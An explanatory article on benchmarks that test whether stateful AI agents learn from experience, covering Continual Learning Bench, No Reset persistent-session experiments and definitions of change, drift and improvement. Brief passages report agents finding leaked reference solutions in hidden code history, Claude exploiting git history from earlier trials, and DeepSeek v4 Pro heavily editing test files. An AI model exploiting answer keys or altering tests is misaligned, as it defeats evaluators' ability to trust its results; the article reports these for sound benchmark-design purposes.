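# Continual-learning benchmarks for stateful AI agents, and how they tell improvement from change

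## Agents that keep state, and why ordinary benchmarks cannot show learning

Continual-learning benchmarks test whether an AI agent gets better at its work as it gains experience. Most tests of AI agents instead present separate problems, clear away the agent's earlier work before each new one, and average the scores. The average is a fair estimate of how well the agent performs with no experience of the work. But many agents now keep conversation history, notes and files from one piece of work to the next. In 2026 several research groups released benchmarks that leave this material in place and set the problems in an order, so that early work can affect later results. These results need careful interpretation, because keeping this material usually changes an agent's behavior but doesn't necessarily improve it.

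### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop so that it can act. The model proposes a command, software carries it out, the result comes back as more text, and the model proposes the next step. The software around the model is called the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes it as the system that processes inputs, directs tool calls and returns results, and adds that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

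United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* distinguishes the harness from the environment, meaning the files, browsers and databases in which the agent works. It also argues that a strong model can do badly on long jobs if its harness lacks structured memory, while a weaker model can be more dependable in a better harness. This matters for a test of learning because the agent's memory is usually kept in the harness. The unit under test is therefore an agent system, meaning the model, its harness and whatever the two use to learn.

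### Where state lives

State is everything an agent system carries from one problem to the next. The simplest place to keep it is the context window, the text a model can read at once. If a session continues, the model can still read its earlier work. When the window fills up, many harnesses replace the older history with a summary.

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss by running coding agents through long sessions with a 200,000-token window. Before each summary, DeepSeek v4 Pro wrote 29% as much output per problem as it did in fresh sessions. In the two problems after each summary, this rose to 46%, but its success rate did not recover. The summaries had apparently dropped information that the model then had to work out again.

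Agents can keep other state outside the context window. An agent can keep a page of notes that the harness inserts into each new prompt. It can use a memory store, which extracts facts from past work and later fetches the few that look relevant. One such system, Mem0, fetched ten at a time when tested in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026). An agent can also save files. In one of the *No Reset* sequences, an agent working in a simulated smartphone wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed in the agent's home directory, and the agent ran it again on later problems with the same limit. Saved tools and written procedures ("skills") work in much the same way. Finally, state can be stored in the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, and updating them changes the model itself.

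*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional assignments, covers all of these cases with one equation:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, and s is everything the system retains outside them, such as memories and skills. e is the experience available at step n (tool results, records of past attempts, feedback), and U is the rule that turns old state and new experience into new state. If an agent's weights are frozen, θ never changes and all learning has to happen in s. The first evaluations on both Continual Learning Exam and Continual Learning Bench covered only frozen-weight systems, so we can infer little from their results about agents that retrain themselves.

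The environment also has state, which a careful test handles separately from the agent's. In the coding sequences of *No Reset*, the conversation and home directory carried over between problems, but the test software reset the code repository to a fixed starting version before each one. Otherwise, an agent might do better on its tenth bug because its ninth patch had changed the code.

### What a reset removes

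Ordinary benchmarks have good reasons to reset the environment between trials. Anthropic advises starting every trial from a clean environment because leftover files can cause several trials to fail together or can inflate the score. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history, the log of code changes, from earlier trials. This contaminates a test of ability, but an agent that does better because it read the record of earlier attempts is also using experience. A benchmark that starts every trial clean therefore cannot measure whether an agent learns from earlier trials.

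If an agent is reset before each problem, its actions on xₜ, the problem in position t, depend only on xₜ. Its expected score on that problem is therefore the same whether the problem comes first or fiftieth, and its scores over the sequence vary only with problem difficulty and luck. If the agent keeps its history Hₜ₋₁, its actions depend on both xₜ and Hₜ₋₁, so its expected score can also depend on the problem's position.

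Parth Asawa, the Berkeley doctoral student who leads Continual Learning Bench, gives an everyday example in *Benchtalks #3* (2026), an interview with Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark. A coding agent that opens a new session may run 60 commands, listing directories and printing files, to find out how a repository is laid out. It does the same in the next session. A human programmer would roughly know the layout after one or two jobs.

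Suppose someone tests this agent on twenty bugs from that repository and resets it before each one. It explores the code twenty times, fixes fourteen bugs and scores 70%. A second agent that is equally skilled but can also keep a map scores 70% too, because each reset erases the map. Even without resets, pass-or-fail grading might hide the difference, since a map can save many commands without leading to any more fixes. The repository sequence in Continual Learning Bench therefore scores correct fixes by how few steps they took.

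Asawa's claim that the human programmer's ability "just doesn't exist in coding agents today" looks too strong. Froger and colleagues took 420 problems from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues, grouped them by repository, and had agents work through up to 40 in a single session. All three models inspected 24% to 32% fewer files than in fresh sessions and made their first edit sooner. So agents do re-explore less when they can still see their earlier work, and much of the waste Asawa describes comes from starting each task in a fresh session.

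The models used the saved effort differently. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within a percentage point of their previous success rates. DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by more than five points, and it edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions. The three models had performed similarly with resets in place, with success rates between 50.4% and 53.8%.

Tests that can detect such effects need their own units. An instance is a single problem with its own score. A task sequence is an ordered series of instances in one environment, and a rollout is one complete pass of an agent system through that sequence. These terms are not standard. Anthropic uses "task" for a single problem, Asawa and colleagues use it for a whole sequence, and in Continual Learning Exam a task is a ladder of five assignments.

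### Two definitions of continual learning

Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, defines continual learning as sample-efficient online learning that is stable over long horizons. "Online" means that the system updates while it works, with no separate training phase. "Sample-efficient" means that it can learn from little experience. "Stable" means that useful knowledge survives long stretches of later work. Asawa adds that retaining knowledge is not enough, because a system must also revise its beliefs when new evidence comes in.

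*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of essays by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, separates whether an agent is a continual learner from how effective a learner it is. The first question is more or less yes-or-no, and the answer is yes if the agent undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Effectiveness is a matter of degree and depends on how constantly the agent updates, how efficiently the updates bring useful knowledge and capabilities, and how well it avoids forgetting what it could already do.

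The two definitions have nearly the same elements, but they differ on agents that learn badly. If an agent writes itself a note after every job and the notes are mostly wrong, it is not doing continual learning under Asawa's definition. Under the other definition, it is an ineffective continual learner.

The second usage has some advantages for testing. An engineer can settle the yes-or-no part by checking whether anything persists in the harness, without scoring any problems, and the definition allows for agents whose updates make them worse. A company that shows its agent has a memory has met only the yes-or-no condition. Asawa's definition is closer to what a benchmark should reward, but it can't be checked by inspection.

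Both definitions allow for learning without changes to the weights. Subramani and colleagues count the instruction files that coding agents already keep as early forms of continual learning, and consider learning within a very long context a weaker form than permanent changes to weights. Asawa wants one test for all the mechanisms, but expects weight updates to eventually go further than notes and context.

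### From overwritten weights to written notes

The concern with stability is the oldest part of the subject. *Continual Learning Exam* traces it to 1989, when research on training neural networks on tasks in sequence showed that later updates could overwrite earlier knowledge. This happens because the tasks share the same weights, and training on a later task adjusts those weights to reduce errors on that task without accounting for the damage to earlier ones. Researchers named this catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* recounts that for a long time they mostly avoided the problem by training networks on data that stayed constant, or on uniform samples of it, rather than on one task after another.

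Work on lifelong learning in the 1990s set a more ambitious goal, that earlier learning should make later learning easier. The term "continual learning" was also in use by then; *Continual Learning with Deep Architectures* (Rish, 2021) cites a 1997 paper by Ring titled "CHILD: A First Step Towards Continual Learning." In 2016 and 2017 researchers turned to deep networks and tried several ways of protecting old abilities. Some methods penalised changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier tasks. Others mixed stored examples from old tasks into the new training, trained the network to keep reproducing its old outputs, or added new parts to it. These methods reduced forgetting but did not eliminate it. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) still describes networks as tending to forget quickly and drastically when they learn something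 new.

By 2020, large language models could also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, and from 2023 researchers built agents on that ability. *CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023) describes two forerunners of its system. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a library of skills written as code. Reflexion has the model reflect on a failed attempt and puts the resulting plan into the prompt for the next try.

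CLIN keeps a list of sentences about cause and effect, mostly in the form "X is necessary to Y" or "X does not contribute to Y". After each attempt, a frozen model rewrites the list using the latest attempt and the three most recent versions of the memory. The simulated world then resets, and only the list persists. On repeated attempts at science tasks in a text-based simulator, CLIN outscored Reflexion by 23 points. Memories from other environments or tasks also raised its first-attempt scores, by 4 points in new environments and by 13 on new tasks. These smaller gains are better evidence of learning, because an agent that retries the same task can improve just by remembering what worked.

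An agent with frozen weights does not suffer catastrophic interference in its original form, because writing a note does not change the weights. The notes can still cause failures if they are wrong, out of date or never read. Asawa and colleagues found that current systems often kept early, mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

### Recalling a fact and working better

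Tests of agent memory are easy to mistake for tests of learning. LoCoMo, from 2024, is a prominent example. According to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), it has the model answer factual questions, summarise events and generate dialogue based on conversations of up to 35 sessions and more than 300 turns. A good score shows that the system can retrieve stored information.

In the repository example, a recall test would check whether the agent can name the file that contains the code for table headers, while a learning test would give it the next bug and count the commands it runs. An agent could pass the first and fail the second if it had stored the file name but searched the whole repository anyway, because nothing prompted it to look the name up. *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, also objects that recall benchmarks do not directly test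 whether remembered information changes later actions. By contrast, an agent that has stored its experience in a reusable script, or in its weights, may work faster but still be unable to answer questions about what happened.

*MemoryArena* (2026) comes closer to testing learning. Its tasks, in areas such as web navigation, planning and formal reasoning, are split into subtasks, and later subtasks depend on what the agent found out in earlier ones. The survey reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo score between 40% and 60% on MemoryArena, and attributes the drop to a gap between passive recall and the use of memory in decisions. That gap probably explains some of the drop, but the two tests also differ in many other ways. MemoryArena's formal-reasoning problems each took senior PhDs eight to ten hours to annotate, and even an agent with flawless recall would presumably fail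 some of them.

Using an earlier result is also different from getting better at a kind of work. A traveller who looks up yesterday's flight booking to choose a hotel has used memory but is no better at planning trips. *Continual Learning Exam* applies this point to benchmarks in which files and applications persist through a long workflow. The persistence lets the agent continue the job, but testing whether the agent has become more capable requires a series of attempts in which it can reuse earlier experience.

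## Change, drift and improvement defined

An agent system has changed if it now acts differently on the same input. It has improved if its average score on a fixed set of tasks is now higher. Change without improvement is behavioural drift. These definitions need care because language models act partly at random and researchers also use "drift" for several other things.

### Change

Let A and B be two states of the same agent system, such as its notes before and after twenty jobs. Write π(a | x, A) for the probability that the agent takes the sequence of actions a when it begins task x in state A. The agent has changed between A and B if

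π(· | x, A) ≠ π(· | x, B)

for at least one task x. The definition compares probabilities because a model can respond to the same prompt in different ways. If an agent opens nine files on one day and four on another, that may be ordinary variation. To find out, a tester has to run the same task many times from each state.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) applies the same criterion to models that companies serve over the internet. Its test sends a model the single letter "x" several times on two occasions and records the probabilities the model assigns to various first words of a reply. It measures the average difference between the two occasions, then shuffles the samples between them many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. The test can detect a single step of further training, which most users would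 probably never notice, so a very small difference is enough to show that an agent has changed.

### Improvement and behavioural drift

Improvement also requires a scoring rule r(x, a) and a fixed distribution of tasks, D. The agent's expected score in state A is

J(A) = E[r(x, a)], with x drawn from D and a drawn from π(· | x, A).

Let J(A) and J(B) be an agent's expected scores in an earlier state A and a later state B, where an expected score is the average the agent would reach over endless runs on tasks from a distribution D. The agent has changed if its action probabilities differ between the two states. It has improved if J(B) > J(A), and its behaviour has drifted if it has changed but J(B) ≤ J(A). An agent that has not changed cannot have improved, since the same action probabilities give the same expected score.

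Whether a change counts as improvement or drift depends on the tasks and the scoring rule. If notes save a coding agent many commands but don't help it fix more bugs, the agent has improved under a rule that rewards speed but drifted under one that counts only fixes.

Testers can only estimate J from a limited number of runs, so a finding of drift is usually provisional. It means that the agent acts differently and no test has yet shown a benefit. Drift can range from harmless changes of habit to serious deterioration.

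Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) give an example of harmful change in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They tested agents whose memories recorded a user's personality traits, such as impatience or concern about cost, in 105 scenarios where those traits were irrelevant. The traits still affected the settings the agents passed to their tools. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The agents had memories in both conditions, so the difference came from what the memories contained.

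### Other things called drift

Concept drift is a change in the environment. Halfway through the database task in Continual Learning Bench, updated electronics prices appear in a new column while the old column stays in place. In the notation above, an agent that keeps querying the old column has the same π as before, but its answers are now wrong because r has changed.

An agent can also mistake new evidence for a changed world. In the benchmark's radio-monitoring task, the agent must find a fixed set of channels, many of which are silent at first. Asawa and colleagues call the resulting drift "epistemic rather than real".

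A provider can also update the model without telling anyone. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes across 14 models at one provider, Fireworks. Their method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

Harnesses change too. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its coding agent, to make it less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. Its internal evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting that spring. A learning test running across those dates could have recorded a drop unrelated to the agent's experience. Running a memory-wiped copy at the same time guards against this, because the update affects both copies.

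*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for these silent updates. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) applies the same term to behavior within a single task. There, drift begins at the step after which the agent's actions no longer follow any faithful route to completing the task, so even an agent with no memory can drift on its first task.

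Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, defines agent drift as progressive degradation and behavioural drift as the emergence of unintended strategies. The paper's proposed stability index treats an agent's first 20 interactions as the baseline and falls as the agent's reasoning and tool use move away from that baseline. The index suits learning agents poorly, because an agent that learned to skip needless exploration would score lower for using its tools differently, even as its work improved.

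### A rise from 40% to 60%

Suppose an agent works through 40 tasks in order, keeping its notes and seeing the correct answer after each task. It solves 8 of the first 20 (40%) and 12 of the last 20 (60%). The rise has at least six possible explanations.

An agent's score may rise because the later tasks are easier. Suppose an agent solves 70% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones throughout. If 5 of the first 20 tasks are easy and 15 of the last 20 are, with the rest hard, its expected score rises from 40% to 60%.

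The rise may also be luck. About 13% of the time, an agent with a constant 50% chance of solving each task will solve at least four more of the last 20 tasks than of the first 20.

The agent may have learned the answer format. If the grader accepts only dates written as 2026-12-05, it may have marked correct answers to several early tasks as wrong. Learning the format counts as improvement if every task in D uses it, but the benefit disappears when the format changes.

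If some later questions repeat earlier ones, the agent may have remembered the answers or where to find them. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a faulty setup left the reference solutions in hidden code history. Agents found them during the early tasks and had reached 100% success by the third. The exploit never appeared in fresh sessions, because each reset erased what the agent had found.

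A longer context can change an agent's behaviour regardless of what it contains. An agent with a long history might write and explore less. If it had been spoiling good answers by second-guessing them, this change alone could raise its score.

Finally, the agent may have learned something real about the environment, such as which tables store prices in cents.

The table shows what each explanation, taken alone, predicts in four follow-up tests. Scrambled memory is the same length as the original memory, but its contents are meaningless. The table assumes that both halves are equally hard, except under the explanation that the later tasks were easier. With equally hard halves, a fresh agent would score 40%, or 50% if the rise was luck.

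| Explanation | Memory-wiped copy on the last 20 tasks | Experienced agent on unseen tasks, compared with a wiped copy | Experienced agent on the first 20 tasks again | Last 20 tasks with scrambled memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier later tasks | About 60% | No better | About 40% | About 60% |
| Luck | About 50% | No better | About 50% | About 50% |
| Answer format | About 40% | Better, until the format changes | About 60% | 40% to 60%, as fragments may still show the format |
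| Remembered answers | About 40% | No better | Near 100% | About 40%, or lower if wrong answers mislead it |
| Longer context | About 40% | Better | About 60% | About 60% |
| Knowledge of the environment | About 40% | Better, but only in this environment | About 60% | About 40%, or lower if false facts mislead it |

Repeating old tasks is the least useful of these tests, because an agent that has kept the old answers will do well whatever else it has learned. Unseen tasks prevent the agent from reusing old answers, but remembering a hiding place like the one in the pilot run could still help it.

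The rise may also have more than one cause. If the wiped copy scores 50% on the last 20 tasks, easier tasks may account for half of the rise and the agent's notes for the rest, or the rise may be luck. It would be hard to tell with only 20 tasks. A tester needs nearly 100 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 40% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

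### An agent that reversed its forecast

Real cases are harder to classify. In the sales task of Continual Learning Bench, an agent forecasts demand for a fictional furniture retailer. The retailer has stores in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. Each round, the agent receives one store's sales for the past year and makes 75 predictions, each for one product in one city and year. The score is one minus the total error as a share of total sales, so a score of 0.945 means the errors added up to 5.5% of sales.

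After a round with that score, one agent decided it had overpredicted several New York products, including king bed frames. It then forecast king bed frame sales of 230, 228, 227, 227 and 228 for 2035 to 2039, and that round scored 0.936. The agent then decided it had underpredicted the same product, and forecast sales of 321 for 2036, rising about 16% a year to 580 in 2040. Its forecast for 2039 rose from 228 to 499.

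This is strong evidence of change. The forecasts overlap by four years, and the agent gave the previous round's errors as its reason for revising. It is not quite proof, because the agent had also received new sales data between the two forecasts.

It is unclear whether the agent improved. Each score covers all 75 predictions, and the two rounds covered different years, so the drop of 0.009 could have come from any product or from a harder round. Asawa and colleagues do not report how the reversed forecast scored, but they treat the case as a failure of stability, in which the latest observations overrode the agent's view of long-run demand. That is plausible, since the growth rates in this task are constant and the two forecasts cannot both be right. However, an agent that was correcting a bad forecast would also have reversed itself. A tester could distinguish the two explanations by saving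 the agent before and after the reversal and having both copies forecast the same products.

The agent may have been improving at the sales task overall even while it went back and forth on king beds. All twelve systems in the benchmark's first evaluation scored higher on that task with their state than without it.

### Stable accuracy, changing internals

A system can also change internally while its behaviour stays almost the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. The brain activity that goes with a familiar sight or action changes over days and weeks, even though the animal behaves as before.

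Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, looked for the same thing in artificial networks. They trained small recurrent networks, which carry internal activity from one moment to the next, on 18 simple cognitive tasks in sequence. While learning each new task, the networks also practised on 300 stored trials from every earlier task, a method called replay. After each task, Si and Qin recorded the networks' internal activity on the same held-out trials from the first task.

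Accuracy was at least 0.95 on almost every task at almost every stage, but the networks' internal activity on the same trials kept changing. The correlation between the activity of two versions of a network fell steadily as more tasks separated them, reaching 0.59 at 17 tasks apart. The average activity of each unit was the most stable measure (about 0.63), and the timing of individual units' activity was the least stable (about 0.43). These figures are averages over ten networks.

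If two versions of a network are each right on at least 95% of trials, they can differ in correctness on at most 10% of trials. So the behaviour had barely changed, and someone looking only at the internal activity would have greatly overestimated the change. Similarly, an agent might rewrite its whole memory file and go on working exactly as before, so comparing saved files can't replace running the agent.

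Preventing internal change can also impair learning. In a related experiment with image-recognition networks, Si and Qin penalised any movement away from the activity patterns of the first task. Stronger penalties reduced the drift and preserved accuracy on that task, but the networks learned new tasks less well. Si and Qin point out that the penalty may have restricted learning in other ways, so this does not prove that the drift itself was useful.

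### Sessions that are never reset

The experiments by Froger and colleagues come closest to testing these definitions directly, because they compare each task in a persistent session, which is never reset, with the same task in a fresh one. They used the coding problems described earlier and GAIA2, a test of personal assistants on a simulated smartphone. From GAIA2 they took 160 tasks about finding information ("Search") and 95 about carrying out requests ("Execution"), and arranged them in 20 sequences. The models attempted every smartphone task five times and every coding problem three times in each condition.

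All three models changed, writing 20% to 60% less in persistent sessions. On GAIA2 the reduction began with the second task, long before the context window was nearly full. Easier late tasks cannot explain the reduction, since each task served as its own comparison.

The effect on scores depends on the measure. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage-point change in average success in persistent sessions. The second is the change in the share of tasks the model solved in every run.

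| Model | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | −1.4 / −1.2 | −3.0 / −6.3 | −0.8 / −4.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.9 / +5.0 | −2.7 / −13.7 | −0.2 / −7.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | −5.3 / −16.3 | −6.3 / −8.4 | −6.1 / −10.7 |

The share of tasks solved every time fell in eight of the nine comparisons, often by much more than the average success rate. This can happen because an agent that solves a task with probability p solves it in all of K runs with probability pᴷ. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks five times each, always solving one and never the other. Its average success rate is 50%, and it solves half of the tasks in all five runs. If it instead has an even chance on both tasks, its average is still 50%, but it solves only about 3% of tasks in all five runs.

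One of the figures looks wrong. GPT-5.4 reportedly solved 60.2% of the coding problems at least once in persistent sessions and 36.9% in all three runs, so its average cannot be above 52.4%, but the reported average is 53.6%. Perhaps some runs were missing. The smartphone results do not have this problem, and they show the same pattern for GPT-5.4 on Execution tasks. However, none of the every-run figures has a margin of error.

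For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the changes in average success are all within the margin of error, so by that measure their behaviour drifted. They would have improved if the score rewarded brevity, but would have got worse in five of six comparisons if it rewarded solving a task every time. DeepSeek v4 Pro got worse on both success measures, although its drop in average success on Execution tasks is within the margin of error.

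Froger and colleagues do not separate the causes. In the smartphone sequences, the apps kept their data from task to task, so an agent's mistake could spoil a later task even if its memory was perfect. Reused scripts may also have contributed. Among 1,574 runs in which agents used scripts to page through records, runs whose scripts had a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything. That comparison does not adjust for differences between models or tasks.

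The agents performed worse with a larger context window. With a million-token window, they kept nearly all of their history, and their success on the coding problems fell below the fresh-session level by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek v4 Pro.

A smaller model, Muse Glimmer-30B, lost 20.2 points on the coding problems in persistent sessions, but only 6.0 after Froger and colleagues trained it on smartphone tasks inside long sessions. The retrained model still wrote less than half as much per problem as it did in fresh sessions, but it used 2.7 turns per problem to test its code, up from 1.1. So writing less was probably not the main problem, as long as the model kept checking its work.

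## What a task sequence needs before learning can show

An agent can learn from a sequence of tasks only if the early tasks reveal something that helps with the later ones. Many sequences don't meet this condition, and you can't tell which from scores alone. A flat score may mean that the agent learns poorly or that there was nothing to learn.

### Three admission criteria

Asawa and colleagues admit a task sequence to Continual Learning Bench only if it meets three criteria. First, it must leave headroom, meaning that systems start well below the maximum score and lack knowledge specific to the task, not knowledge a better-trained model would already have. Second, its instances must share latent structure, which consists of hidden regularities the agent has to discover for itself. Third, the environment must give feedback the agent can learn from, such as error messages or failed tests.

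It helps to imagine an ideal agent that draws every valid conclusion from its experience. Let b(x) be the highest expected score this agent could reach on instance x with no history, and b(x, H) the highest it could reach after history H. The value of experience in a sequence is then

V = E[b(x, H) − b(x)],

averaged over the instances. V is never negative, because the ideal agent can ignore its history, although a real agent can be misled by its notes and do worse. If V is zero, even a perfect learner gains nothing, and a flat score is no evidence of poor learning.

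Without headroom, V is small because b(x) is already close to the maximum. If the benchmark's database had clearly labelled columns, a good model could answer most questions straight away, and remembering earlier ones would hardly help.

Low scores don't guarantee room for improvement through learning, since a stronger model might raise them without learning anything during the test. In an August 2026 talk, Asawa said that if GPT-6 has no better way of learning from experience than GPT-5, it shouldn't score higher on the benchmark just because it is stronger.

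The published results allow a rough check, because subtracting a system's gain (its score with state kept minus its score with state wiped) from its total gives the score of its memory-wiped copy. In the radio-monitoring task, that score is 19.76 out of 90 for all twelve systems, presumably because an agent without memory can do little more than copy out the signals in front of it. In the poker task, the wiped copies won from 36.5 to 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) over 120 hands. Some models play better poker than others even with no experience of their opponents, so this task falls well short of Asawa's standard.

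If the instances share no structure, the history contains nothing relevant and V is again zero. Missing feedback instead leaves mistakes uncorrected. An agent that reads cents as dollars will keep repeating the error unless it finds out that its answers are wrong.

One of the benchmark's own tasks, forecasting patients' survival, only loosely meets the feedback criterion. The agent never sees its scores and has to learn by comparing successive medical studies. The studies contain evidence about the disease, but the agent gets no sign that a particular forecast was wrong.

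Very generous feedback changes what a test measures. *AhaBench* (2026) compares agents that see only the answers to earlier problems with agents that also receive working code. With answers alone, GPT-5.4 solved 20% of computations with two linked steps and 10% of those with four. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 10% of the two-step computations, and every other multi-step result in this condition was zero. With the code supplied, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 80% of three-step computations and 70% of five-step ones. Each size had only ten problems, but the contrast is large. Agents that receive code mainly have to adapt and run it rather than work out the method themselves.

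### Why chaining old problems usually fails

While building the benchmark, Asawa was often asked why chaining existing problems together wouldn't be enough, for example by giving a model the AIME, an American mathematics competition, one problem at a time. An agent might learn from the first few problems that every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, but the problems don't depend on one another, so solving one would do little to help it solve the next.

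Asawa and colleagues' criteria rule out chains of unrelated problems. They write that the criteria rule out chaining instances from existing benchmarks, but this is too strong as a general rule, because their own coding task consists of 19 issues from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software bugs.

The 19 issues come from two Python libraries, nine from tablib and ten from tenacity. Each has a description of at least 600 characters and a fix that changed between 8 and 300 lines, and none concerns only documentation or tests. Asawa and colleagues applied these filters, then took the most recent run of remaining issues in each library that spanned no more than a year and had no gap longer than 120 days.

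Issues selected this way probably involve many of the same files and test commands. In the long coding sessions run by Froger and colleagues, agents inspected fewer files than in fresh sessions, which also suggests that repositories contain information agents can reuse. But that doesn't show that fixing the fourth tablib bug makes the fifth easier. Both libraries are also public, so a model may have seen the code, and even the fixes, during training, which would leave it less to discover.

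*SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) had already arranged GitHub issues in chronological order within each repository. Its memory system stores a summary of each attempt and whether it succeeded, then adds the most relevant summaries to the prompt for later issues. Asawa and colleagues consider it the closest earlier benchmark, but object that its pass-or-fail scores are saturated, leaving little room for improvement. Their own scoring counts steps, which leaves somewhat more room.

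Some researchers mix unrelated problems on purpose. In one setting of *AgentStream* (2026), the agent works through a shuffled stream of tasks from several benchmarks while keeping one state throughout. This can show whether memories of one kind of task interfere with work on another, but it is a poor test of how well an agent learns, because nobody knows how much there is to learn from the stream.

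### The six tasks

The first release of Continual Learning Bench has 301 instances in six sequences.

| Task | Instances | Hidden structure | Score | Planned changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | The full set of 13 channels in a 168 MHz band | Overlap between reported and true occupied frequencies | More channels become active after scans 30 and 60 |
| Coding | 19 issues | Layout, test commands and conventions of two repositories | Correct fixes, with more credit for fewer steps | New repository after issue 9 |
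| Survival forecasting | 20 datasets | Traits that determine survival in a fictional disease | Information gained over a simple average, in bits | Five studies, each with its own columns and sampling bias |
| Database questions | 40 questions | Table names, units and quirks of the data | Correct answers, with more credit for fewer queries | Database migration after question 20 |
| Poker | 120 hands | Fixed strategies of three opponents | Average profit per hand | New opponent after hands 20, 50, 60 and 95; two of them return |
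| Sales forecasting | 12 years | Growth rates and price effects for groups of products | One minus total error as a share of sales | Visible store rotates; irrelevant columns change every four years |

Even an agent that learns perfectly can't always reach the stated maximum score, so the gap between its score and the maximum can overstate how much it could still improve. A perfect score in the radio task requires reporting all 13 channels from the first scan, although eight of them are almost entirely silent for the first 30 scans. In the coding task, it requires fixing every bug in a single step. The poker maximum, 9.49 big blinds per hand, is more realistic. It comes from simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand but can't see the hidden cards. A learner, however, has to play some hands to discover those strategies.

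### The database task in full

To build the database task, Asawa and colleagues sampled 50,000 products from each of three Amazon categories (office products, electronics and musical instruments) and put them, with their reviews, into one database of ten tables. A domain expert wrote 40 questions about the data. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, before it submits an answer. A correct answer after q queries scores

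r = 1 − q/15,

and a wrong answer scores zero.

Asawa and colleagues deliberately made the database awkward. The price column is called "prc" and the timestamp column "ts". Electronics prices are in whole cents, while prices in the other two product groups are in dollars. Electronics has no table of product attributes, and musical instruments has no table of product categories, so a query that works for one group may fail for another. The database also contains decoys, such as an out-of-date average rating that exists for only 30% of office products.

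In Question 8, the agent has to count the verified purchases in electronics. If it has already learned that electronics reviews are in the table "g2_reviews" and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, it needs one query and scores 14/15, or about 0.93. The official maximum of 1.0 isn't attainable on a question like this, because counting the rows takes at least one query.

A fresh agent would, by the benchmark's estimate, need two or three queries to rediscover the table and column names, and would lose at most 0.2 points by doing so. But across all 40 questions, the memory-wiped copies scored only about 9% to 21% of the maximum. They must have lost most of their points by answering wrongly or by using up nearly all their queries. So although the task is nominally about efficiency, much of the benefit of experience comes from answering correctly.

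After question 20, the database changes in four ways:

- Electronics gets a new price column with updated prices, and the old column stays.
- Office product reviews get a new text column for verified purchases, but only 70% of its rows contain a value.
- Musical instrument reviews get separate year and month columns, and 30% of the original timestamps disappear.
- The attributes table for musical instruments gets the suffix "_legacy" and loses some rows, and a new table replaces it.

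Some of these changes are much easier to notice than others. A query that uses a table name no longer in the database fails with an error. A query on the old price column still runs and returns believable but outdated figures, and one that counts reviews by the old timestamp returns too low a count. An agent can discover the last two problems by inspecting the tables again or by learning that its answers were wrong. Much of its old knowledge is still useful, so discarding all its notes would be wasteful.

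The paper describes the migration as something the agent must detect, but Asawa said in the August talk that the model is told about it, so it is unclear how much warning the agent gets. An agent that knows about the migration only has to work out which of its notes are still true, while one without a warning must first suspect that something has changed, which is probably harder. The two versions would test different abilities, so anyone comparing results needs to know which one the agent faced.

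### What experts can and cannot establish

Two of the benchmark's authors review each proposed task against the criteria. Two or three experts in the relevant field then review the task's specification and judge whether the work is realistic, whether knowledge from early steps is useful later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. The authors used the experts' comments to refine the tasks. Each expert spent an average of 2.14 hours per review cycle, with a range of 1 to 4.5 hours.

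This kind of review is good at catching unrealistic setups. An epidemiologist, for example, knows whether medical studies record the same trait under different names. But experts reading a specification can only predict that an agent could learn the hidden structure from the instances provided. In the notation above, they can say that V is probably above zero, but not how large it is.

In the survival task, for example, the agent plays an epidemiologist studying a fictional disease, Vardan-A Syndrome. It receives 20 datasets from five studies, and after each one it must estimate survival at 12, 24 and 36 months for 36 patient groups. No single study measures every relevant trait, and each recruits a biased sample, such as people from workplaces or volunteers at a health fair. The agent therefore has to combine evidence across studies and work out for itself which columns mean the same thing.

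Experts judged this structure learnable, but Asawa and colleagues report that no tested system extracted it. The highest-scoring system totaled 0.96 bits over the 20 datasets, less than a third of the 3.24-bit maximum, and did no better with its memory than without it.

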